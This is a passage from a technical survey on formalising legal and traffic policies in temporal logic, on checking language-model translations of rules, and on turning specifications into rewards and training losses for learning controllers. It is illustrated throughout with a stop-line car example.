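A direct transcription fails immediately, because a court order then implies FA, which contradicts G¬A. Governatori therefore moves the exceptions into the conditions of the rules. The repair clause also needs a different form. The obvious formula for a breach, G¬A ∧ A, can never be true, since G includes the present moment. He introduces a new operator, ⊗, instead. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true of a run if A never happens, or if A happens at some moment and B happens then or later. His formalisation is

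N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)

N2: C → FA

N3: G¬A → G¬D

N4: FA → FD

In a run with no court order, an organisation collects both personal and medical information at time t₁ and destroys the personal information at t₂. N1 is true at t₁ because B follows A. N2 is true because C is false. N3 is true because A happens, which makes its condition G¬A false, and N4 is true because A and D both happen. From t₂ onwards the organisation collects neither kind of information, and all four formulas remain true. The organisation therefore complies according to N1 to N4, even though it collected medical information without permission. Governatori described the case to about a dozen legal professionals, from corporate counsel to high court judges, and all of them said collecting the medical information was illegal.

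### The reply by Alechina, Dastani and Logan

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in these four formulas and not in LTL. They describe the different kinds of run directly. A run is fully compliant if

G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)),

weakly compliant if

F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D),

and in violation if

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))).

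Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. In a run that is not in violation, nobody collects medical information without a court order, and a later destruction repairs every illegal collection of personal information. Such a run is weakly compliant if it contains at least one illegal collection and fully compliant if it contains none. Governatori's run is in violation because D happens at t₁ without C.

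They attribute the problem to N2, which mistranslates "permitted" as "will eventually happen". Even when no medical information is involved, N2 is false of an organisation that obtains a court order and never uses it, although that organisation has broken no rule. N4 has the same fault. It should make D lawful whenever A is, but it requires D to happen if A does. N3 should forbid D whenever A is forbidden, but its condition is that A never happens. Once an organisation breaks the ban on A, N3 no longer restricts D, so the illegal collection of medical information doesn't count as a violation.

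### What each side has shown

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can correctly separate legal runs from illegal ones. Governatori had conceded that his example defeats only one formalisation, but he considered the alternative useless because, if people first work out which runs are legal and derive a specification from them, checking the runs against it tells them nothing new. This objection does not apply to the three formulas. Alechina and colleagues derived them from the act, so checking any organisation's records against them can still reveal violations.

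Governatori is right, though, that people have to do the legal reasoning first. Somebody had to work out that "unless the organisation is permitted to collect personal information" amounts to "unless C", and the formulas contain only the outcome. This matters when the law changes. Suppose an amendment allows organisations to collect personal information with the person's consent (K). In the list of rules, we add "if K, then A is permitted", and the last rule extends the permission to medical information automatically. In the three LTL formulas, C occurs six times, and somebody has to replace it with C ∨ K each time. If the amendment instead allows the collection of medical information in emergencies (E), only the conditions on D should change. The formula for full compliance then becomes

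G((C ∨ ¬A) ∧ (C ∨ E ∨ ¬D)),

and the other two need similar surgery. The research literature has paid little attention to such changes. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 frameworks from the literature up to 2017. Most did not consider changes in the law or users with legal training, and most relied on people to extract the rules by hand.

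Permissions can disappear when a policy is translated into LTL. If we delete R2 and limit R1 to crossings without a wave, the new policy allows exactly the same runs as the old one, so G(cross → wave) describes full compliance with both. The two policies could still differ if the city later closed the junction to traffic during parades. An explicit permission to follow an officer's signal might override the closure, whereas the absence of a ban could not.

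Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008) keep the temporal operators without merging the rules in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, which formalizes US regulations on blood banks. One rule requires a hepatitis B test for every donation, except as provided in another rule, which exempts source plasma. A further rule specifies which kind of test kit to use when a test is required. These rules could be merged into one obligation about donations other than source plasma, but the full version of the first rule has six exceptions with their own qualifications, and a merged obligation can be exponentially larger than the original rules. Dinesh and colleagues therefore label each statement as an obligation or a permission and let its condition refer to what other statements imply. A permission matters only as an exception to an obligation, and no run can violate it. However, evaluating a reference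 can take a lot of computation, since it involves checking whether one temporal formula entails another. Based on a case study of the regulations, they identify a condition under which tests that need less computation are enough.

Governatori notes that his paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, so replacing temporal operators with deontic ones does not by itself solve the problem. If an act is permitted whenever it happens in at least one legal situation, and a situation with a repaired breach counts as legal, then the breach itself counts as permitted.

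### The stop-line policy in LTL and with explicit time

The method of Alechina and colleagues works for the car as well. A run complies fully if G(cross → wave). It contains only repaired breaches if

F(cross ∧ ¬wave) ∧ G((cross ∧ ¬wave) → (F stop ∧ F report)),

and at least one unrepaired breach if

F(cross ∧ ¬wave ∧ ¬(F stop ∧ F report)).

These formulas distinguish a car that crosses unlawfully but then stops and reports it from a car that drives off. A single conjunction of all the rules could not make this distinction. But `F report` is true even if the report arrives a year later, and one report can make up for two crossings.

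LTL can express a deadline by repeating X, but with one state every half second, a deadline of ten seconds takes up to 20 of them. Rules with explicit times are easier to read. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, use rules that link observed events (H) to expected events (E). In their notation we can write

H(breach(n), T) → E(report(n), T₂) ∧ T₂ > T ∧ T₂ < T + 10.

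If breach number n happens at time T, a report with the same number must follow within ten time units, so one report can no longer cover two breaches. Chesani and colleagues prove that every LTL formula can be translated into this formalism without changing which runs comply. However, the proof procedure may not terminate, whereas compliance is decidable in propositional LTL.

Another option is a logic with both temporal and deontic operators. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine "next", "until" and an "ought" for each agent, and prove that the resulting logic is decidable. It can express, for example, that a borrower must pay interest every year until she repays the loan. However, it cannot express priorities between rules, so exceptions would still have to be written into the rules' conditions.

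We can test whether a formalisation of the car's policy avoids Governatori's paradox by adding a rule R5, which forbids the car to use the bus lane beyond the line unless it is permitted to cross. A car that crosses unlawfully, stops, reports and then uses the bus lane has repaired the crossing but still broken R5. In the list of rules, R5 refers to the permission in R2, so it will also cover any permission to cross that somebody adds later. It therefore makes sense to keep the list as the master version and generate temporal formulas from it for the tools that need them.

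### Structured English and rules for robots

Writing rules in restricted English before translating them into logic avoids some ambiguities. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Its language, FRETISH, has fields for a requirement's scope, condition, component, timing and response, and uses the word "shall". R3 could be written as "upon unlawful_crossing the car shall within 10 seconds satisfy stopped". FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic, and the "within" clause adds the deadline that plain F lacks.

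Even restricted English can be misleading. In FRETISH, a requirement scoped "after" a mode takes effect only after the last moment at which that mode holds, as *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) explains. If *crossing* is a mode and the duty to report applies "after crossing", a car that keeps crossing unlawfully does not have to report until it has crossed for the last time. FRET's simulator and diagrams help users notice such effects. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), a case study on an aircraft engine controller, the industrial partner found FRETISH requirements "much more clear" than the originals and said that the tool forces people to think about what a requirement means.

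FRETISH has no field that marks a sentence as a permission. Users can link parent and child requirements to organise them, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) notes that these links have no logical force. R2 therefore has to go into the condition of R1, as in LTL.

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are built around exceptions. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use them to specify how a robot should respond to particular circumstances. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a healthcare robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

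Some earlier formalisations treated "unless" as an inclusive "or", which does not work for chains of exceptions because the chain can be translated in two ways that give different results. Let p mean that the robot opens the curtains, q that the user is undressed and r that the user is highly distressed. If the user is undressed but calm, p ∨ q ∨ r allows the robot to leave the curtains closed, but (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) requires it to open them. The improved rule form makes the order of the exceptions explicit: "when c₀ then a₀, unless c₁, in which case a₁, unless c₂, in which case a₂", and so on.

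Tools can also check a set of SLEEC rules for internal problems. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two methods. One uses process algebra, a mathematics of interacting processes, to find problems between pairs of rules, and the other, LEGOS, examines the whole set. The rule form has a weakness for policies such as the car's, because each exception comes with an action. Writing "unless an officer waves, in which case the car crosses" turns a permission into an instruction, which is close to the mistake in N2.

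### Defeasible rules during training

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions, permissions and breaches directly, and a theorem prover can apply it while a controller is learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), a program, the normative supervisor, translates the current state and the applicable rules into a defeasible deontic theory. It passes the theory to a theorem prover and uses the conclusions to decide whether to punish the learning agent with a negative reward. The training method balances avoiding these punishments against the agent's ordinary goal. Neufeld reports that the approach works regardless of the size of the punishment.

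With this approach, a new exception to the policy requires a new rule in the supervisor rather than a new reward formula, although a controller already trained on the old rules would need more training. The supervisor also depends on the same definitions as any other formalisation. If it classifies a construction worker as an officer, it will reason correctly from a false premise.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead derives an agent's obligations from a probabilistic temporal logic, which suits uncertain environments. But it does not yet deal with conflicts between norms, which priorities are meant to resolve.

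### Language models as translators

Language models can draft formal rules far faster than people. They could also apply the English rules directly to each case, but they are not reliable at this. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage, immigration and housing law. Frontier models performed poorly on the difficult ones, whether they reasoned in English or wrote programs for a solver. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models look up the statutes as needed. This improved some results on difficult tasks, but weaker models often got worse at numerical ones.

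Formalising the policy once lets people correct the formal version before anyone relies on it. Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, late 2025) describes how it works. The system splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each into variables and logical rules. The system then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules. Experts can review and repair the result.

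*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a guardrail for web agents, automates more of the process. It uses the language model GPT-4o to extract individual policies from documents, together with their definitions, scope and references, and translate them into LTL. GPT-4o then revises inaccurate rules, splits compound rules and replaces vague terms with observable ones. It also merges terms that it classes as redundant, which is risky, as the merging of *stop* and *report* into *comply* showed. Review by human experts is optional.

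Chen and colleagues expect some of the extracted rules to be wrong, so they give each rule a weight learned from data. This limits the harm from a bad translation, but it also allows other rules to outweigh a prohibition. The guardrail detected 90.1% of rule violations, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. These figures measure how well it judges an agent's behaviour, not how many of the LTL rules match the original documents.

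Saha and colleagues tested translation directly by having two language models, each at two settings, turn 108 sections of Virginia's driving laws into formulas. The sections averaged 273 words. All four translations were equivalent for only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the instructions in an existing robot benchmark, which average nine words. Success on short instructions is therefore weak evidence that a model can formalise a traffic code.

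### Checking the formal rules against the policy

One way to catch mistakes is to translate the formulas back into English and show them to someone who knows the policy. Amazon's system does this with fixed templates instead of a language model, because a model might write a fluent paraphrase of what the formula should have meant rather than what it does mean. A literal paraphrase of Governatori's N2 would have read "If there is a court order, personal information will be collected at some point," which would have exposed the mistake.

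A program can do part of this check by translating the paraphrase back into logic and comparing the two formulas. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses this kind of round trip, but warns that even formulas that pass need independent expert review before they are used in safety-critical applications.

Concrete cases are often easier to judge than formulas. Each of the following runs tests for a mistake discussed above.

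| What happens | Correct verdict | Mistake it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| An officer waves, but the car stays where it is | Compliant | "Permitted" translated as "will eventually happen" |
| An officer waves and lowers her arm before the car crosses | Compliant | *Wave* true only while the arm moves |
| The car crosses unlawfully, stops and reports | Repaired breach | All rules joined into one conjunction |
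| The car crosses unlawfully twice and reports once | Policy owner must decide | One report silently repairs both crossings |
| The car crosses unlawfully, stops, reports and uses the bus lane | Breach of R5 | A repaired breach treated as permission |

The policy's owner should judge each case before seeing what the formulas imply. Software can also generate cases, as in Amazon's system, where a solver produces scenarios from the formal rules. If a user finds a scenario wrong, the rules have a fault. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends separate question-and-answer tests to check how the system translates users' language into logic. In June 2026 it added tools that help customers revise a policy after such tests.

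Comparing independent translations of a policy shows which cases to ask about. Saha and colleagues convert each candidate formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run and accepts or rejects it. They compute runs that one candidate accepts and the others reject, or the reverse. For the stop-line policy, G(cross → wave) accepts a car that waits forever because no officer comes, but ¬cross U wave rejects it. A person can judge whether this car follows the policy without knowing any logic. In their system, though, language models judge the runs, and the translators revise their formulas until they largely agree.

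This process converged for 107 of the 108 sections, although one of the resulting formulas was true of every run. For each of the other 106, two of the researchers examined one of the shortest runs that violated the formula, and a third decided when they disagreed. The majority was confident that the run also violated the law in 89 of the 106 cases. This test is limited because a formula can classify one run correctly and still misclassify many others.

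Amazon's system compares translations of the answers it checks. Its researchers tested this on about 1,700 decisions. With a single translation, the system approved 317 valid answers and 27 invalid ones. When three language models had to produce translations that agreed, it approved only 10 invalid answers, but it also approved only 169 valid ones, 14.9% of all valid answers. The researchers report "soundness" of 99.4% because wrong approvals made up 0.6% of all decisions. A system that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure. About one in 18 of the answers that Amazon's system approved was wrong.

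Agreement between translators is weaker evidence when they are similar, since they may misread a sentence in the same way. *FOL-Proof* (2026) therefore compares a language model's formula with one from a deterministic program that analyses the sentence's grammar. If the program cannot handle the sentence or the comparison is inconclusive, the system gives no verdict. However, comparing translations cannot establish which meaning of an ambiguous sentence was intended. Saha and colleagues found the instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there" in an existing benchmark. This could either forbid the robot to visit AP2 before AP1 or allow it. The benchmark counted only the more lenient reading as correct, although the wording does not rule out the stricter one.

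## Turning a specification into a reward or a training loss

An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, but a reinforcement learner receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes its controller to collect more reward. Training it to satisfy a formula this way requires translating the formula into rewards, and this translation can lose meaning too.

The theory usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next states. The learner can try actions but does not know these probabilities. Once we fix a controller, each formula has a probability of being true of the resulting run, and the rewards have an expected total.

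The satisfaction condition for comorphisms does not apply to a translation from a formula into a reward, because a reward does not make sentences true. We can still compare which controllers are best under each. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls a translation optimality preserving if every controller that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This must hold for all transition probabilities, because the person writing the reward does not know them.

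The definition concerns only the best controllers, so a reward could meet it and still rank a terrible controller just below the best one. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, we also want nearly maximal reward to guarantee a nearly maximal probability of satisfying the formula.

### From a formula to a reward machine

Suppose the car should eventually cross the stop line, but not before an officer has beckoned it. Let *beckon* be true only while the officer's arm is moving. The task is then

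(¬cross U beckon) ∧ F cross.

The second part gives the learner a reason to drive, since a parked car already satisfies the written policy's G(cross → wave).

The first step is to turn the formula into an automaton whose states record what has happened so far. The automaton starts in *waiting*. If the officer beckons, it moves to *cleared*, and a later crossing moves it to *done*. If the car crosses without beckoning, it moves from *waiting* to *failed*. If the officer beckons at the same step as the car crosses, it moves directly from *waiting* to *done*. The automaton never leaves *done* or *failed*, and a run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches *done*.

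The formula GF depot means that the shuttle visits the depot infinitely often, so a single visit is not enough to satisfy it. Automata for such formulas accept a run if it visits certain states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an automaton of this kind.

The second step combines the automaton with the environment to form a product. Each product state pairs an environment state with an automaton state, such as "3 m before the line, *waiting*" or "3 m before the line, *cleared*". The car's camera may show the same picture in both, but the controller should act differently. Each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, so the probability of satisfying the formula stays the same.

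The third step assigns rewards to the transitions that matter for acceptance. Here the car receives 1 when the automaton enters *done* and 0 otherwise. A standard learning algorithm can then run on the product.

We can also express the automaton and the rewards as a reward machine, which has finitely many internal states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for the reward on each transition. Alur and colleagues point out that combining a reward machine with the environment preserves the value of every controller. The specification's meaning can still be lost in the choice of rewards and in how the learner adds them up.

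### What a reward without memory can express

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show why a reward machine needs internal states. A car should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step it can stay where it is or drive to the station, from which it then returns. Suppose the learner maximises the long-run average of a reward that depends only on the current transition. A car that visits once and then stays put forever gets the same average as one that never visits, whatever rewards are chosen, because both average the reward for staying put. A reward machine can distinguish them by counting the visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

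*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards without memory when the learner discounts later rewards. It defines a task as a set of acceptable controllers, a ranking of controllers or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. For each definition, it gives tasks that no such reward can express. One such task requires different actions in two states. An example is a car that must charge at exactly one of two stations. Let r₁ and r₂ be what charging at each station adds to the car's total reward. The two acceptable controllers earn r₁ and r₂, charging at both stations earns r₁ + r₂, and never charging earns 0. If both acceptable controllers earn the most, then r₁ = r₂. This value can't be negative, because never charging would then earn more, and it can't be positive, because charging at both would then earn more. It must therefore be 0, so all four controllers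 tie.

Despite this result, training can still produce an acceptable controller. With r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −1, the best controller charges only at the first station, which is acceptable. This reward is optimality preserving in the sense of Alur and colleagues, whereas Abel and colleagues require every acceptable controller to be optimal. The stricter requirement matters if someone later uses the same reward to judge other cars, because the reward would penalise a car that charges only at the second station.

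Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable controllers in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, a single reward may not work in all of them. These results assume finite environments, deterministic controllers and a discount factor that is part of the environment.

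Some counterexamples don't matter in practice, such as one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) where two controllers differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which memoryless rewards can express three classes of more practical tasks: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

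### How discounting changes the task

Most learning algorithms multiply a reward received after k steps by γᵏ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. This keeps infinite sums of rewards finite, but it also gives earlier rewards more weight, whereas the formula F cross ("eventually cross") is satisfied no matter when the crossing happens.

Suppose one controller sets off at the officer's first gesture. The gesture is meant for its car with probability 0.9, in which case the car completes a lawful crossing after 1 step. A second controller waits for an unmistakable signal and always completes a lawful crossing, after 20 steps.

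| Measure | Sets off at once | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0.9 | 1 |
| Reward with γ = 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.99²⁰ = 0.818 |
| Reward with γ = 0.999 | 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899 | 0.999²⁰ = 0.980 |

At γ = 0.99, training favours the car that crosses unlawfully one time in ten. The ranking changes at about 0.9945, so 0.999 is high enough here. But if the clear signal takes 107 steps (under a minute at two decisions per second), the careful car earns 0.898 and again ranks below the other car. For any fixed γ below 1, γⁿ approaches 0 as the delay n grows, so a long enough delay always reverses the ranking.

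Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, is optimality preserving for "eventually reach the goal", so a more elaborate reward machine does not help. Their proof uses an environment with two initial actions. At first, one action always leads to the goal and the other leads to a dead end, so the first must have a higher expected discounted reward by some margin. Because of discounting, only a limited number of early steps can noticeably affect this margin. They then change the probabilities so that the first action occasionally fails and the second reaches the goal with probability 1, but after a very long wait. The second action's early steps almost always look the same as before, so the first action still has the higher expected discounted reward.

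The proof assumes that we choose the reward and the discount before we know the transition probabilities. If we knew that a best controller always finishes its successful runs within 20 steps, and that every worse controller is at least 0.1 less likely to succeed, any discount above 0.9945 would be safe. Several published translations from LTL to discounted rewards have such a threshold. Alur and colleagues note that these thresholds depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

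### Averages instead of discounts

Finite delays do not affect the long-run average reward. If the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after a lawful crossing, the two controllers in the table average 0.9 and 1, which equal their probabilities of success. For a safety rule, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 afterwards.

GF depot is harder, because the average reward also depends on how often the shuttle visits the depot. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 per visit. A shuttle that breaks down at the start with probability 0.1, and otherwise visits every 10 steps, has an expected average reward of 0.09 per step. One that never breaks down but visits every 1,000 steps averages 0.001, although only this shuttle is certain to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine whose only input is whether *depot* is true can avoid this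 problem in every environment.

Le and colleagues solve this by having the machine read the environment's states as well. They look for regions of the product in which a controller can stay forever while satisfying the formula. A reward of 1 for every step in such a region would not work, because the shuttle could collect it while parked on the road outside the depot. The machine therefore prescribes one action for each state, chosen so that a shuttle following them keeps passing through the depot. It gives a reward of 1 per step until the shuttle deviates, so the reward no longer depends on how often the shuttle visits the depot.

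This version requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Le and colleagues remove that requirement with a machine that records every transition that occurs and updates its prescriptions. A controller that has lost its reward can regain it when the machine records a new transition. The resulting translation preserves optimality for every LTL formula, and a policy with a near-optimal average reward is guaranteed to have a near-optimal probability of satisfying the formula. However, the translation requires a finite number of states, all fully observable to the learner, and the general machine can be exponentially large.

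*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) nevertheless calls reward machines less expressive than LTL, on the grounds that they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot specify infinite sequences. This limit applies to a machine that must recognise success after finitely many steps, but the reward machines of Le and colleagues avoid it because the learner averages their rewards over an infinite run.

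To find a controller that maximizes a given average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. The discount factor in round k is 1 − 1/k, and the permitted error shrinks from round to round. With probability 1, every controller from some round onwards is optimal, but nobody watching the training can tell whether it has reached that round.

### What finite training can guarantee

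Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this uncertainty is unavoidable for most formulas. They consider algorithms that, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a controller within ε of the best. The number of trials may depend on δ, ε and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Such an algorithm exists if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true.

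A barrier with two buttons illustrates the reason. In one world, each press of the left button opens the barrier with probability p, and each press of the right button locks it forever with probability p. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. Most presses do nothing, and until one does, the learner can only guess which world it is in. Yang and colleagues show that the learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) trials. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 trials if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of trials is enough for every environment. The theorem holds even if the learner can choose the state in which each trial starts.

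Safety rules have the same problem. A controller that never crosses unlawfully satisfies G(cross → wave) with probability 1. If a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing unlawfully at each step, it will eventually do so on an endless drive, so it satisfies the rule with probability 0. Finite training can hardly distinguish the two controllers. Over an hour's drive of 7,200 steps, however, the second still obeys the rule with probability 0.993.

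Limiting the length of the drive therefore makes the rule finitary and restores the guarantee. Replacing "eventually report" with "report within 20 steps" does the same. Yang and colleagues list other options, such as knowing the smallest transition probability in advance, or accepting an algorithm that outputs a bound on how good its controller is, even if the bound turns out to be useless. A designer who cannot use any of these has no guarantee after finitely many trials.

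Later work has made learning in the limit more practical, under narrower assumptions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that trains on one unending run without resetting the environment. The method can also optimise a second goal, such as low energy use, among the controllers that best satisfy the formula. It applies only to formulas φ that are equivalent to Fφ, so nothing the car does in a finite time can violate them. This excludes G(cross → wave). The nearest formula the method can handle, FG(cross → wave), allows any finite number of unlawful crossings. The method also assumes that the learner can recover from its mistakes, which rules out environments where a car can be permanently wrecked.

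*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) returns to the basic task of reaching a goal. Every LTL formula reduces to this task in a suitable product. The algorithm keeps an estimated probability of success for each state and action. After each trial step, it moves the estimate towards the best estimate available in the next state, counting the goal as 1 and failure as 0, with no discount. With probability 1, the estimates converge to the true probabilities, which would be 0.9 and 1 for the two controllers at the line.

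The usual proof for this kind of learning relies on the discount. Chang and Bansal instead use the expected time until the run ends in success or failure, so they have to assume that no controller can avoid both for ever. A car that can stay parked before the line for ever violates this assumption. The standard remedy merges each region where the car could stay indefinitely into a single state, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible. With 10,000 states and three actions, the learning algorithm stores tens of thousands of numbers, whereas a full table of transition probabilities would have 300 million entries.

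### Adding hints without changing the task

If the only reward comes after a lawful crossing, an untrained controller has little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards to guide it, but these can change the task. Suppose the car gets 0.02 for each step it spends at the line, to encourage it to drive there. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there forever earns 0.02/0.01 = 2, more than the reward of 1 for crossing, so the optimal controller never crosses.

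Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted hints add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows. Every controller starts in s₀, so every total shifts by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, whatever the transition probabilities are. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell developed the method in 1999.

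If the line has potential 0.5 and all other states have 0, the car receives a reward of 0.495 for arriving at the line. It then receives −0.005 for each further step there and −0.5 for leaving, so it gains nothing by loitering. The potential can also depend on the reward machine's state, for example to reward the car for waiting until the officer has beckoned. If runs can end, the final states need potential 0, since otherwise the leftover term would favour some endings over others.

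Reward shaping preserves the original ranking of policies, even when that ranking is wrong. With a discount of 0.99, the car that sets off at the first gesture still earns a higher return than the one that waits.

### Turning a formula into a loss

Some specifications relate a network's inputs directly to its outputs. For example, the stop-line controller's specification requires the network to give braking the highest score wherever the braking rule applies. Training can then use a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from meeting the requirement. The training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating formulas into such losses.

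Suppose the car is 12 m from the line and moving at 10 m/s, a state in which it must brake. The network gives braking a score of 1, coasting 3 and accelerating 6. The specification requires braking to score higher than coasting and higher than accelerating. Let the truth value of each condition be 0 if it holds and otherwise minus the shortfall, which gives −2 and −5. The truth value of the whole formula, which joins the two conditions with "and", can be the sum of these values or their minimum. The loss is minus that truth value.

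| Situation | Values of the parts | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −2, −5 | −7 | −5 |
| Coasting falls to 2 | −1, −5 | −6 | −5 |
| Coasting falls to 1, accelerating rises to 7 | 0, −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Original scores, first part written twice | −2, −2, −5 | −9 | −5 |

The minimum does not reflect the improvement in the second row because it depends only on the worst part. In the third row, the sum improves even though the worst violation has grown. The sum also changes when a requirement is repeated, as in the last row, even though the formula's meaning stays the same. Training then puts more weight on that requirement.

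Shadow-lifting means, roughly, that improving one part of an "and" improves the whole. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that any "and" built from a minimum or maximum lacks this property. Idempotence means that "φ and φ" has the same value as φ, which is not true of the sum. Associativity means that the grouping of three or more parts does not matter. The average is shadow-lifting and idempotent but not associative. Averaging −2 with −4 and then the result with −6 gives −4.5, whereas averaging −4 with −6 and then the result with −2 gives −3.5.

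*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) reports that Varnai and Dimarogonas, who introduced shadow-lifting, suggested that no differentiable logic can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. We can prove this if we strengthen shadow-lifting so that improving either part of a conjunction always improves the whole. Let a and b be different values, and let c be the value of "a and b". By associativity and idempotence, "c and b" equals "a and (b and b)", which equals "a and b". Replacing a with c therefore leaves the value unchanged, so by the strengthened property c must equal a. By the same argument on the other side, c equals b, which contradicts the assumption that a and b differ.

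*Logic of Differentiable Logics* compares several logics, each of which lacks at least one desirable property. DL2 treats "and" as a sum, so it lacks idempotence. Gödel logic uses the minimum, so it lacks shadow-lifting. A logic based on signal temporal logic lacks associativity. The choice of logic also affects soundness, the link between a formula's numerical value and its truth. DL2 and Gödel logic are sound in this comparison, but the signal-based logic is not. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) notes that the meaning of soundness differs significantly between logics, so a claim that a loss is "sound" should come with a definition.

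Even a sound loss can be zero when a strict inequality fails because both sides are equal. If braking must score higher than coasting but both score 3, the shortfall is 0 and so is the loss. Requiring braking to score at least 0.1 higher fixes this.

Training also computes the loss only at particular inputs. Suppose the samples at 10 m/s are the whole-number distances from 10 m to 17 m, and the network brakes correctly at all eight, so the loss is zero. The coasting score may still rise above the braking score between 12 m and 13 m. If it does so at 12.5 m, a car that decides there would coast for half a second, brake with 7.5 m left and stop 2.5 m past the line. As with the test suite for the obvious braking rule, adding samples would not cover every distance, so the network's condition still needs a proof.

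## Stating and checking properties of a reward model

Unlike a reward machine built from a formula, a learned reward model has no rules that a person can read, only weights learned from examples such as human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers who want to rely on its scores have to state what they expect of them and then check the network, because, as with the controller, a low training loss does not guarantee that the scores meet those expectations.

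### Properties worth stating

Let x be the list of numbers that the reward model receives and R(x) the score it returns. For the stop-line car, x contains the crossing speed v and the officer's signal w, as before. Suppose it also contains a number c for the car's colour. The following properties should hold for all inputs x and x′.

| Property | Formula | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | L ≤ R(x) ≤ U | Every score lies between 0 and 1 |
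| Monotonicity in feature i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other features equal → R(x) ≤ R(x′) | With w and c fixed, a slower crossing never scores lower |
| Invariance | x and x′ differ only in irrelevant features → R(x) = R(x′) | Repainting the car does not change the score |
| Preference | Good(x) ∧ Bad(x′) → R(x) > R(x′) | Every lawful crossing scores above every unlawful one |

Bounds apply to one input at a time. They matter when developers add R to other rewards, because an unbounded score could outweigh the others. The other properties all compare two inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, by Xie, Kersting and Neider, uses the invariance formula to define fairness, replacing the car's colour with a sensitive feature such as sex or race.

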